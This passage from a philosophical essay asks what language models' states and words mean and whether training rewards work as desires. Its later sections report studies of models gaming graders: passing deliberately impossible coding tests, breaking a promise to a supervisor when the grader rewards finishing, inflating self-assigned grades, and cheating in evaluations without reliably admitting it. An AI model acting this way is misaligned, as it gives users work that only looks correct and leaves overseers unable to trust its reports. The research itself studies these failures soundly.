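The saving is greatest, at 0.69, when half the texts are correct, and falls to 0.06 when 99% are. Even at 99%, small models first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, learned to distinguish correct texts from incorrect ones.

To show that falsehoods cluster in real text too, Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. Two events from the same article both had the label "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence, because these labels record how an article presents an event. For example, an accurate report that a strike never took place would contain a "certain-false" event.

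In the artificial texts, the "true" ending is just the one that occurs most often with a given subject, which in the imagined corpus would be "Peano". A model might still group the Peano sentence with the falsehoods if that sentence mostly appeared alongside other mistakes, but a mistake that careful writers shared would count as true.

Different models also develop similar internal structures, which some researchers explain by saying that all their data comes from the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that a state can correlate with many things at once, such as a dog and the light reflected from it, so similarity between two models doesn't show what their states are about. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, holds that a language model represents a class of appropriate pieces of language rather than the world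 directly. That view fits a state whose success depends only on the next word.

### Is truth a standard for a base model's states?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that a base model's states may represent the world, but deny that any of them are beliefs. Falsity alone makes a belief defective, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't one. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model's states only have to capture the probabilities in its training data, because that is what training adjusts them to do. A false but simple picture of the world would not be defective if it helped the model learn the data most efficiently.

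Hofweber and colleagues think fine-tuning can change this. If people reward truthful answers, training selects states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of what the states are for. A camera could have the same effect, and so could text that developers had chosen because it was true, but not text that merely happened to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings may track only what the raters believe. Raters who credited Peano, for example, would teach the model to credit him too.

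Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to inferring how a system works from what its training optimises. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, since they agree that a true picture of the world probably helps with prediction. The comparison raises a harder problem for them because, if a state's standard of correctness comes only from what selection favoured, a human belief should count as correct whenever it aids reproduction. Success semantics avoids this because a human belief serves many desires, whereas a base model's states serve one end.

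Even if Hofweber and colleagues are right, their argument is about belief, not truth conditions. The woman who imagines being a head chef represents something false, so a state can have a truth condition without aiming at truth. On their account, fine-tuning can turn representations into beliefs, but those representations may already have had content.

### Kinds of grounding

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone can't supply that content. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands, learns to predict their messages, and then impersonates one of them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean only what the castaways read into them.

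People often put this by saying that the octopus's words lack grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five things that "grounding" can mean:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements that have to do with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
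| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding answers the octopus argument, because every other kind of grounding connects one representation to another, which then needs its own connection to the world. They allow a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.

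The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for carrying that information. Language models easily meet the first condition, because the people who wrote their training text were in contact with the world. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

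The second condition is harder for a base model to meet, because its immediate function is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue mainly from fine-tuning on human preferences. If judges rank pairs of answers purely on factual accuracy, and training makes the more accurate answers more probable, then training selects states for carrying information about the facts. The model needn't always be accurate, because a state can have this function and sometimes fail to perform it.

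Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about prediction alone is more tentative. It relies on Othello-GPT, a model trained on game records to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that encoded whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they changed a square's owner in the activations, the model's predictions changed to fit the new board. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that text prediction "may sometimes be enough", most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games.

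Othello suits this argument because a correct list of moves determines the position on the board. Other text can be wrong about its subject, as when every writer credits a theorem to the wrong person. Instrument records can be wrong too. A model that predicts a temperature log has to track the temperature, but if the thermometer reads two degrees high, the best predictions will also be two degrees too high.

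Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that if reference depends on feedback, two identical models could differ in whether they refer. Fine-tuning would leave an already optimal base model unchanged, but only the fine-tuned copy would refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a result of this kind. They imagine that pre-training alone happens to produce exactly the weights of a fully trained model. The states that fine-tuning had grounded in the fully trained model would be ungrounded in its duplicate. Outcome rewards make Søgaard's case less far-fetched, because a model that always succeeds learns nothing from them. Whyte's theory avoids this difficulty, as it does with the chance duplicate of a person.

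### Reference through a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue, without appealing to fine-tuning, that a language model's words can refer. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

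Ordinary nouns work in a similar way, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who calls an elm a beech is still wrong, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Putnam also imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants' word "water" refers to that liquid, even if they know no chemistry.

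The words in a model's training text therefore have histories, which can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. When a model trained on the imagined corpus writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, it produces a false sentence about Peano, even though the sentence was the best prediction.

This holds only if models belong to the community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They doubt that drawing the right inferences is an obstacle, since models learn connections between words. Intentions are more of a problem. Speakers needn't intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, or Luke would have referred to Gödel. But they may need at least an implicit intention to use a name as others do. Children apparently manage this, but it is unclear whether models can. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposing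 side.

Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. If he learned to write normal messages, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. This shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person and wants to get out, so someone who doubts that models have intentions can treat his case differently from theirs.

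Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first show how a model's words could refer even if it had no intentions. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into the copier. Its meaning is derivative, because it comes from an author who had beliefs and intentions. If a program copied single words at random, each word would keep its meaning, but any resulting sentence would be a fluke and mean nothing as a whole. Language models, by contrast, write intelligible sentences because their training text is intelligible, and they would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence gives even a model's new sentences derivative meaning, whether or not the sentences are true.

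Newly invented names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a real historical figure under a made-up name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", a member of the Committee of Public Safety who died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although probably nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from human raters, the model's creators, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader. They have doubts about all four, but find the reader the most promising.

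A simpler explanation would be that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this theory some credence should take such cases as evidence that models have these attitudes. But an interpreter can identify Robespierre only by reading the rest of the answer as ordinary English. The explanation therefore starts from the meanings of words, whereas success semantics tries to derive content from action.

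### Words and internal states

What a model's words mean and what its internal states represent are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss words, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss internal states and the outputs they help to produce. In the imagined corpus, the word "Peano" may refer to a man while the internal state behind it represents only what writers tend to put next. A photocopier is an extreme case, since its copies refer to things but none of its internal states do.

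A community can also help to fix what someone thinks. Luke got his belief about Peano from a sentence he read, but the belief is about Peano partly because he expresses it by using the name. Extending this to a model would require finding an internal state that its sentence expresses, and a state that only tracks which name is common doesn't seem to qualify.

If the community view is right, a model's words have their meaning before its first outcome reward. "Gödel", for example, refers to Gödel in the base model's output and still does after training. Better evidence for a claim doesn't change its truth condition either. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" when it comes from a calibrated test and when it comes from a text-only model that has learned what such reports usually look like. The sentence has the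 same truth condition in both cases, but the test has error checks that the model lacks.

Outcome rewards could still affect what the model's internal states represent. Suppose a model is asked who proved arithmetic incomplete, and a verifier gives 1 for "Gödel" and 0 for "Peano". Training would then weaken the state that follows what most writers say and strengthen whatever leads to "Gödel". That might be a state that represents who proved the theorem, or only which answer earns the reward. The word "Gödel" would refer to the same man either way, and the designers relied on that when they chose the correct answer.

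## Whether a training reward can play the part of a desire

In success semantics, an action succeeds when it fulfils the agent's desire, so the model needs something that functions as a desire. What counts as success for the model partly determines whether rewarding the answer "Gödel" strengthens a state about the theorem or one about the reward.

Someone's desire for dry clothes combines with her beliefs to cause action. If she believes that today is sunny, the desire leads her to hang the washing outside. The desire's fulfilment condition is that the clothes get dry. If it is one of the basic desires that Whyte starts from, its fulfilment makes her more likely to do the same thing again.

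A language model trained on outcomes offers four candidates for this role, and none of them does all of this work alone.

| Candidate | Combines with beliefs to cause action? | Has a fulfilment condition? | Does fulfilment reinforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | No | Only the verifier's test | Yes, during training |
| An estimate of future reward | Only if the model uses it to choose actions | No, it is accurate or inaccurate | No |
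| A goal stated in the prompt | Yes | Yes, borrowed from the words | Only if training rewards that task |
| A lasting goal installed by training | Yes, in some experiments | Yes, but it is hard to identify | Only during training |

### The reward signal

The reward of 1 that a model gets for answering 77 to the question about primes reinforces whatever produced the answer, but it usually isn't among the tokens the model reads. It also comes after the attempt, so it can't combine with anything the model believed while working on the problem. After the company releases the model, there is no reward.

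In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent but doesn't generally become its aim. Suppose someone eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If few of those thoughts were about reward, she mostly comes to want things like pizza and company. If she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, she might come to care about reward itself.

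Turner's other example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever in the robot recognises trash and picks it up. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its training hasn't given it a motive to press the button.

Turner answers the objection that training, because it selects agents for getting reward, should produce agents that want reward. He argues that evolution selected organisms for reproductive success without making that their aim, and that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. But this also means that the history of rewards may not show what the agent wants, as happened with the cheese and the corner of the maze.

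The size of a reward has no meaning by itself, either. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the form of a sentence, and preferences between policies to its meaning. Two sets of rewards can differ in form but mean the same thing because they rank policies in the same order. For example, the group-relative advantage would be the same if the verifier gave 7 for a success and 3 for a failure, instead of 1 and 0. With two successes in eight, the mean would be 4 and the standard deviation about 1.73, so a success would still have an advantage of +1.73 and a failure −0.58, and the model would learn the same thing.

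Rewards that depend only on the current step can't express some preferences. Suppose an agent dates two letters, and its designer wants both to use the same format, whether day first or month first. If each letter earns a separate reward for its own format, the two consistent policies together earn the same total as the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem to this effect. A verifier that scores the finished attempt avoids the problem because it can compare the letters.

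Outcome rewards can therefore express a lot of what designers want. According to the reward hypothesis, every goal can be thought of as maximising expected total reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that this requires, among other things, a preference or indifference between any two outcomes. Someone who thinks happiness and justice can't be compared doesn't meet this requirement. But even if the hypothesis were true, an agent trained on a reward might not have the goal its designer had in mind. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) make the same point in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* about experiments, where the subjects' preferences may not match the rewards on offer.

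### Estimates of future reward

A model may contain an estimate of how much reward a half-finished attempt will earn, even when developers train no second network to make one. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether the model would reach the right answer. The predictions were about as good using less than 1% of the units in a layer as using the whole layer.

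They also found units that tracked changes in the chance of success, such as a change of +0.5 when a paragraph of reasoning raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.8. They call these units "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected.

To test whether the model depends on the units that predict success, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time. The model normally solved 75.2% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark. Across four early layers, its average score fell to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random units. Zeroing the selected units in one of these layers also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests, but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than four points. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected units overlap with those that have unusually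 large activations, and those units could matter for other reasons.

Even if these units estimate reward, an estimate seems more like a belief than a desire, because a forecast of failure can be accurate without fulfilling anything. The estimates would come closer to desires if the model chose its next step by comparing them.

Turner quotes Steve Byrnes's remark that even experts sometimes talk loosely, as if agents trained by reward planned to maximise it. Byrnes has in mind agents that plan using a learned model of the world. Such an agent finds some imagined futures more desirable than others, and a separate process adjusts these desires to match the rewards that arrive. This process can't identify exactly what earned a reward, so it assigns credit to whatever the agent was thinking about at the time, which might be food, a friend or the reward itself. The agent's estimates of value then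 work as desires, mostly for things other than reward. Xu and colleagues' experiments don't show that language models plan like this.

### The reward theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder, building on Dretske's account, set out the reward theory of desire in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in a 2014 book. As *Desire's Own Reasons* summarises their view, someone desires a thing if her reward system treats it as a reward. On this theory, wanting pizza usually causes someone to feel good about pizza and to go and get some, but the desire is distinct from both. *Desire's Own Reasons* itself treats desire as a cluster that includes motivation, feeling and attention.

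To have a desire in Schroeder's sense, a language model would have to represent an outcome, such as its program running correctly, and that representation would have to help produce a signal that changes the model's later behavior. In ordinary outcome training, the reward comes from a verifier instead, and it doesn't depend on whether the model represents its own answer as correct. The "dopamine neurons" respond to unexpected progress, but Xu and colleagues don't show that these neurons cause any learning.

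One could say instead that the model, the verifier and the training program together form a system that desires correct answers. But that system no longer exists after training, when people most want to know what the model's states are about.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a case that fits the theory better, because the model's own assessment drives its learning. The model writes an answer and grades it from 0 to 1, and the grade is its reward. A grade of 1 therefore brings the highest reward however bad the answer is, and the models in the experiments did inflate their grades. If they acquired a desire, it was for high grades rather than good answers.

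Even in this case, the reward theory assumes that the model's representation of a high grade already has content, so it still can't provide the starting point that success semantics needs.

### Goals in the prompt

An instruction such as "sound an alarm two hours after the backup finished" combines with beliefs as a desire should. If the server agent believes the log's finish time of 14:30 is in UTC, it sets the alarm for 16:30. If it then learns that the log is an hour ahead of UTC, it sets the alarm for 15:30 instead, without being retrained.

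Abel and Ho consider this flexibility the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for it by changing a reward that an animal has learned to get, such as by moving the water in a rat's maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place probably has a goal that combines with what it knows, while one that keeps going there may only have a habit. Goals also combine with each other. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will still go on practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually.

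The instruction about the alarm has a fulfilment condition because its words have meanings. This is a problem for success semantics, which is meant to explain content without assuming meaning. Suppose S, the agent's state about the log, gets its content from a goal, and the goal gets its content from English. Then we also need a theory of how English words get their reference, such as the view that a community of speakers fixes it.

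The meaning of the words also doesn't determine what the agent is aiming at. The instruction might produce an internal state that makes the agent set alarms two hours after the log entry was *written*, which could be some time after the backup finished. The agent would then be pursuing a different goal, even though the meaning of the words hadn't changed.

People borrow goals in this way too. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still agree to fetch an elm branch. But she also has hunger, thirst and other desires that don't depend on words, and Whyte's theory can start from those. It is unclear whether a language model has anything similar.

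### Do models pursue their score?

A lasting goal could make up for this if outcome training produced one. Turner's argument suggests that such a goal would usually concern something that accompanies reward, like putting trash away. But he notes that he hadn't analysed agents that begin as language models. These models have been trained on text about rewards and graders before they receive their first reward. If thinking about the grader helps them score well, training can strengthen that habit.

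There is evidence that this happens. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied saved checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of training before any safety training. An automated judge searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about scoring or oversight that go beyond the scenario it was given. Metagaming became more common as training went on, in both alignment and capability tests. In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tasks.

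Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a scenario where the length hardly changed. By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% in that scenario, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether a fall means the model has stopped thinking about its score or has only stopped writing those thoughts down.

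A model can think about its score without wanting a high one. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test that distinguishes the two. The model is instructed to give one number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that another will earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It was also more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade", but didn't follow those labelled "cost" or "loss". The model was responding to what the labels mean, which it presumably learned from text.

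*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models act on a goal of satisfying the grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. None of the documents described a model acting on the preferences. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model gives more weight to the grader's preferences than to the users'.

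The documents have to include both preferences because a model that read only about graders might assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers had found this in earlier experiments.

They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the model trained to please graders used a particular style 81 percentage points more often when it believed graders liked it and users didn't than when it believed the reverse. The method identified the right party in most of the tests, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

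They then gave checkpoints of o3 a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
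| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, models also came to prefer the grader's style over other parties' styles more strongly during training, while their preferences among users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests preferred the grader's style more strongly too. On short programming tasks, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for another.

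These experiments resemble moving the water in the rat's maze. They were meant to change only the model's beliefs about the grader, and its behaviour changed as it would if it wanted to satisfy the grader. The late checkpoint therefore seems to have a lasting goal that combines with its beliefs. It was acting on a representation of what a grader would reward. It can't have been responding to the reward signal, because it was no longer being rewarded. So a desire can be about reward, even though the reward signal is not itself a desire.

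The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run before safety training, and teaching a model false beliefs may change it in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also mention evidence from another model: when Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

It remains unclear what would fulfil the goal, because the model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish these motives, and *A Toy Environment* argues that nobody can currently tell them apart in this model.

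The researchers also assume that the copies believe what the documents say in ordinary English, and they infer a goal from those beliefs. Richens and colleagues instead took an agent's goals as given and inferred its model of the world. The two methods can infer goals from beliefs or beliefs from goals, but neither explains where the content of both comes from.

### Combining reward history with prompted goals

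No single candidate does everything a desire does, but perhaps two together can. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent steers towards from the measure of success that trains it. People steer and learn at the same time, but a model with fixed weights only steers. This suggests a combined view in which prompted goals motivate the model and its reward history determines what those goals are about.

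Suppose the instruction about the alarm produces an internal state, G, which together with the agent's beliefs leads it to set the alarm clock. During training, the verifier gives a reward if the alarm goes off on time, and the reward strengthens G's tendency to cause actions like that. On the combined view, this history makes G a desire for the alarm to go off on time. The instruction triggers G, but the meanings of the instruction's words don't determine what G is about. Butlin's view that learning can give a system its goals lends this some support.

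However, the view doesn't fit Whyte's account, on which the content of a basic desire depends on what *would* reinforce the agent's behaviour. After release, the model's weights are fixed, so nothing would reinforce its behaviour. Appealing to what would happen if the company resumed training makes the content depend on which verifier it would use. If that verifier rewarded late alarms, G would be a desire for late alarms, although nothing in the model had changed. A defender of the combined view should therefore follow Dretske and appeal to past reinforcement. The drawback is that a model with the same weights but no training history would have no such desires, as with the chance duplicate of a person.

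The view also has difficulty with new instructions, because most of what users ask for never came up in training. It could say that rewards fix the content of parts of goals, which the model then recombines. But the model can't simply combine the behaviours that were rewarded. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that has learned one route to a big cheese by way of a blue one, and another by way of a pink one. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss the other two. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a route. So the rewards would have to give content to something in the rat that represents the blue cheese as a goal, separately from the route.

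The rewards also have to single out one outcome from several that occur together. Whenever the agent earned a reward, the alarm went off on time and the verifier approved the attempt, so G could be a desire for either. Training on many different tasks would separate approval from any particular result, such as an alarm going off, but approval would still accompany every reward. Within a single task, one outcome occurs without the other only when the verifier makes a mistake. If it approves a late alarm, the reward strengthens whatever made the alarm late.

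## Passing the tests or writing a correct program

Code verifiers regularly make mistakes like this. People can catch these mistakes because they can check what a program does without relying on the tests used to reward it.

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. Once it has a draft, an internal state, D, leads it to stop editing and submit the program. If the program passes the tests, the reward strengthens D's tendency to have this effect. D might mean "this program is correct", where a correct program does what the written specification asks, or it might mean "this program will pass the tests".

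Here are imagined results for 1,000 attempts:

| | Passes the tests (reward 1) | Fails the tests (reward 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 700 | 30 | 730 |
| Wrong program | 40 | 230 | 270 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

A wrong program can pass if the tests miss its fault. For example, a program that wrongly drops repeated numbers can pass if none of the test lists contains any. A correct program can also fail because a test requires something that isn't in the specification, such as a particular function name.

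D occurs in all 1,000 attempts. If D means that the program will pass, it is true in 740 of them, and the reward is 1 in exactly those 740. If D means that the program is correct, it is true in 730, and the reward matches D's truth value in 930 attempts (the 700 correct programs that pass and the 230 wrong ones that fail).

The remaining 70 attempts raise familiar problems for Ramsey's principle. The 30 correct programs that fail the tests are like the trip to the locked cupboard, where true beliefs led to failure. The 40 wrong programs that pass are like the traveller who caught his train because his watch was fast.

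Training does not correct for either. Suppose all the attempts were at one problem and formed a single group. The mean reward would be 0.74 and the standard deviation about 0.44, so each program that passed would get an advantage of +0.59 and each one that failed would get −1.69. Training would encourage each of the 40 wrong programs that passed as much as each of the 700 correct ones. It would discourage each of the 30 correct programs that failed nearly three times as strongly as it encouraged each one that passed. Even so, the average advantage would be +0.50 for a correct program and −1.35 for a wrong one, so the model would learn to write more correct programs whichever of the two D meant.

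### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are nearly always flies or other insects, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. The frog's internal state that triggers the snap could be about flies, food or small dark things.

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's perceptual state is about flies or about small dark things. Where all the small dark things are flies, a frog that snaps at small dark things gets the same meals as one that snaps at flies. Ruth Millikan held that the state is about food, because the snap does its job only if there is food to catch. Karen Neander held that it is about something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the job of detecting such things.

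Success semantics gives roughly Millikan's answer. A frog that snaps at a pellet stays hungry, so the success condition for snapping is that there is food there.

Passing the tests is usually a sign that a program is correct, just as being small and dark is usually a sign that something is a fly. But the frog gets no meal when the small dark thing isn't a fly, whereas the model still gets its reward when a passing program isn't correct. If reward plays the part of food, the reasoning that makes the frog's state about food makes D about the tests. To conclude that D is about correctness, a defender of success semantics needs another measure of success, such as fulfilling the goal stated in the prompt.

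### Fit, explanation and behaviour

The simplest way to choose between the two contents is to take the one that fits the rewards better. "The tests will pass" fits better, by 1,000 to 930. It also does better on Nanay's probabilities. A correct program earns the reward 96% of the time and a wrong one 15%, a difference of 0.81, whereas a passing program always earns it and a failing one never does, a difference of 1.

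However, the designers defined the reward as passing the tests, so this result was certain before the model wrote anything. Perfect fit also doesn't pick out a single content, because "the verifier will output a 1" and "the training program will record a success" fit all 1,000 attempts too. Prema's cherry raised the same difficulty, since several events between her tongue and her brain correlated with the reinforcement equally well. The earlier comparison for the server agent's report gives another reason for doubt, because the content that fit best there included the network and the helpful colleague.

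Blackburn's approach favours correctness over passing the tests, because it is based on what explains the successes. Of the 740 programs that passed, 700 passed because they were correct. A function that sorts every list correctly will pass any fair sorting test. Passing the tests hardly explains why a program earned the reward, because earning the reward just meant passing them.

But here too there is another explanation. "This program gives the right output for the lists in the tests" explains all 740 passes, including that of the program that drops repeated numbers. As with Blackburn's bird and insect, the best explanation depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to know why the training produces good software will mention correctness, while someone checking the tests for gaps will mention the particular lists. The best explanation also depends on what proportion of the passing programs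 are correct. If 400 of the 740 had been wrong, correctness would no longer explain most of the successes, and the approach doesn't specify the proportion at which the content of D would change.

Another approach is to separate the two conditions and see what the model does, as researchers did in CoinRun by moving the coin. If the model can see that the tests contradict the specification and still submits whatever will pass, then the prospect of passing is enough to make it submit. This approach examines the model itself and not only its record of rewards. The drawback, as with the maze network, is that behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs, so a model that can't distinguish correct programs from passing ones may act just like a model that can but aims to pass.

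### Tests that contradict the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) turned this last approach into an experiment. They took 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to resolve a reported issue in open-source software. They used a language model to alter the tests so that no program could both follow the specification and pass.

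Each task had two altered versions. The "one-off" version changed the expected result of a single test. For example, one problem asks for a count of certain numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added another that contradicted it. For the tasks from SWE-bench, a version was discarded if the original human solution, or leaving the code unchanged, could still pass.

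The models could read the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions told them to put the specification first. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted every pass as cheating. These are some of the results for GPT-5, the strongest programmer among the models they tested:

| Source of the tasks | Altered tests | Instructions | Share of tasks passed |
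|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Strict, with the option of stopping to ask for human help | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | One-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | Looser | 92% |

If behaviour directly settled the content of D, D would be about the tests in the last row and about the specification in the row above it, even though the model's weights were the same. It seems more likely that GPT-5 had information about both and that the instructions affected which it acted on. The loosest instructions asked for a program that followed the specification *and* passed all the tests, so a model that passed the tests was obeying at least that part of the instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 also passed more than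 85% of the time when the instructions asked only for a program that followed the specification.

The option of asking for help gives the best evidence that the model could tell the two conditions apart. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, yet the models' scores on the original tasks fell only slightly. If GPT-5 had been giving up at random, it would have failed many of the original tasks too, so something in it must have responded to whether the task was possible. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

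The experiment separates the tests from the written specification, but neither is the same as what the user wants. In real software projects, a test is often good evidence of what the owners want, and specifications contain mistakes. A model that follows the test may therefore be trying to write the right program but trusting the wrong document. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 cited compatibility with older software to justify a change that contradicted its task, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had simply misunderstood.

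A later experiment connects this behaviour to reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in programming environments where it could earn rewards for passing without doing the task properly. The model's pass rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. In terms of the imagined attempts, these environments made the group of 40 much larger, and the model then followed the tests more often when they disagreed with the specification. This suggests that a verifier's errors matter more than their share of the rewards would indicate, because reward favours one condition over the other only in attempts where the verifier is wrong.

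### When a model admits it

A 2026 follow-up gave six newer models the conflicting versions of the 103 LiveCodeBench problems, with five attempts at each. Whenever a model passed, it was asked in the next message whether it had "reward hacked" (earned a score in a way the designers didn't intend) and told to answer yes or no.

| Model | Impossible tasks passed, out of 103 | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|
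| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 83 |
| GLM 5.1 | 78 | 77 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2 | 2 |

In all, the models admitted it 263 times out of 267. They may have represented the difference between passing the tests and solving the problem, or they may have been ready to answer yes to any such accusation. The follow-up can't distinguish these explanations, because models were asked only after they had passed an impossible task. To find out which is true, someone would have to ask the same question after honest solutions to ordinary problems and see whether the answers changed.

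The admission would show that the model can represent the difference, but not that it did so when it submitted the program. A model can reread the whole conversation before it answers, including the specification, the tests and its own program. It might notice the contradiction only then, just as a person may realise she took a wrong turning only when someone asks.

Reasoning written before the action is better evidence on that point. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, where each task sets limits on what the model may do. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that some models considered in writing whether an action would count as cheating, and then took it. These models were aware of the distinction between cheating and permitted actions, and acted against it. In many other cases, the models' reasoning didn't mention whether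 the action was cheating.

In the same evaluations, models didn't reliably acknowledge what they had done when asked, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI accepts that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. So a denial doesn't show that a model lacks the distinction either, because the model may draw it in a different place from the evaluators.

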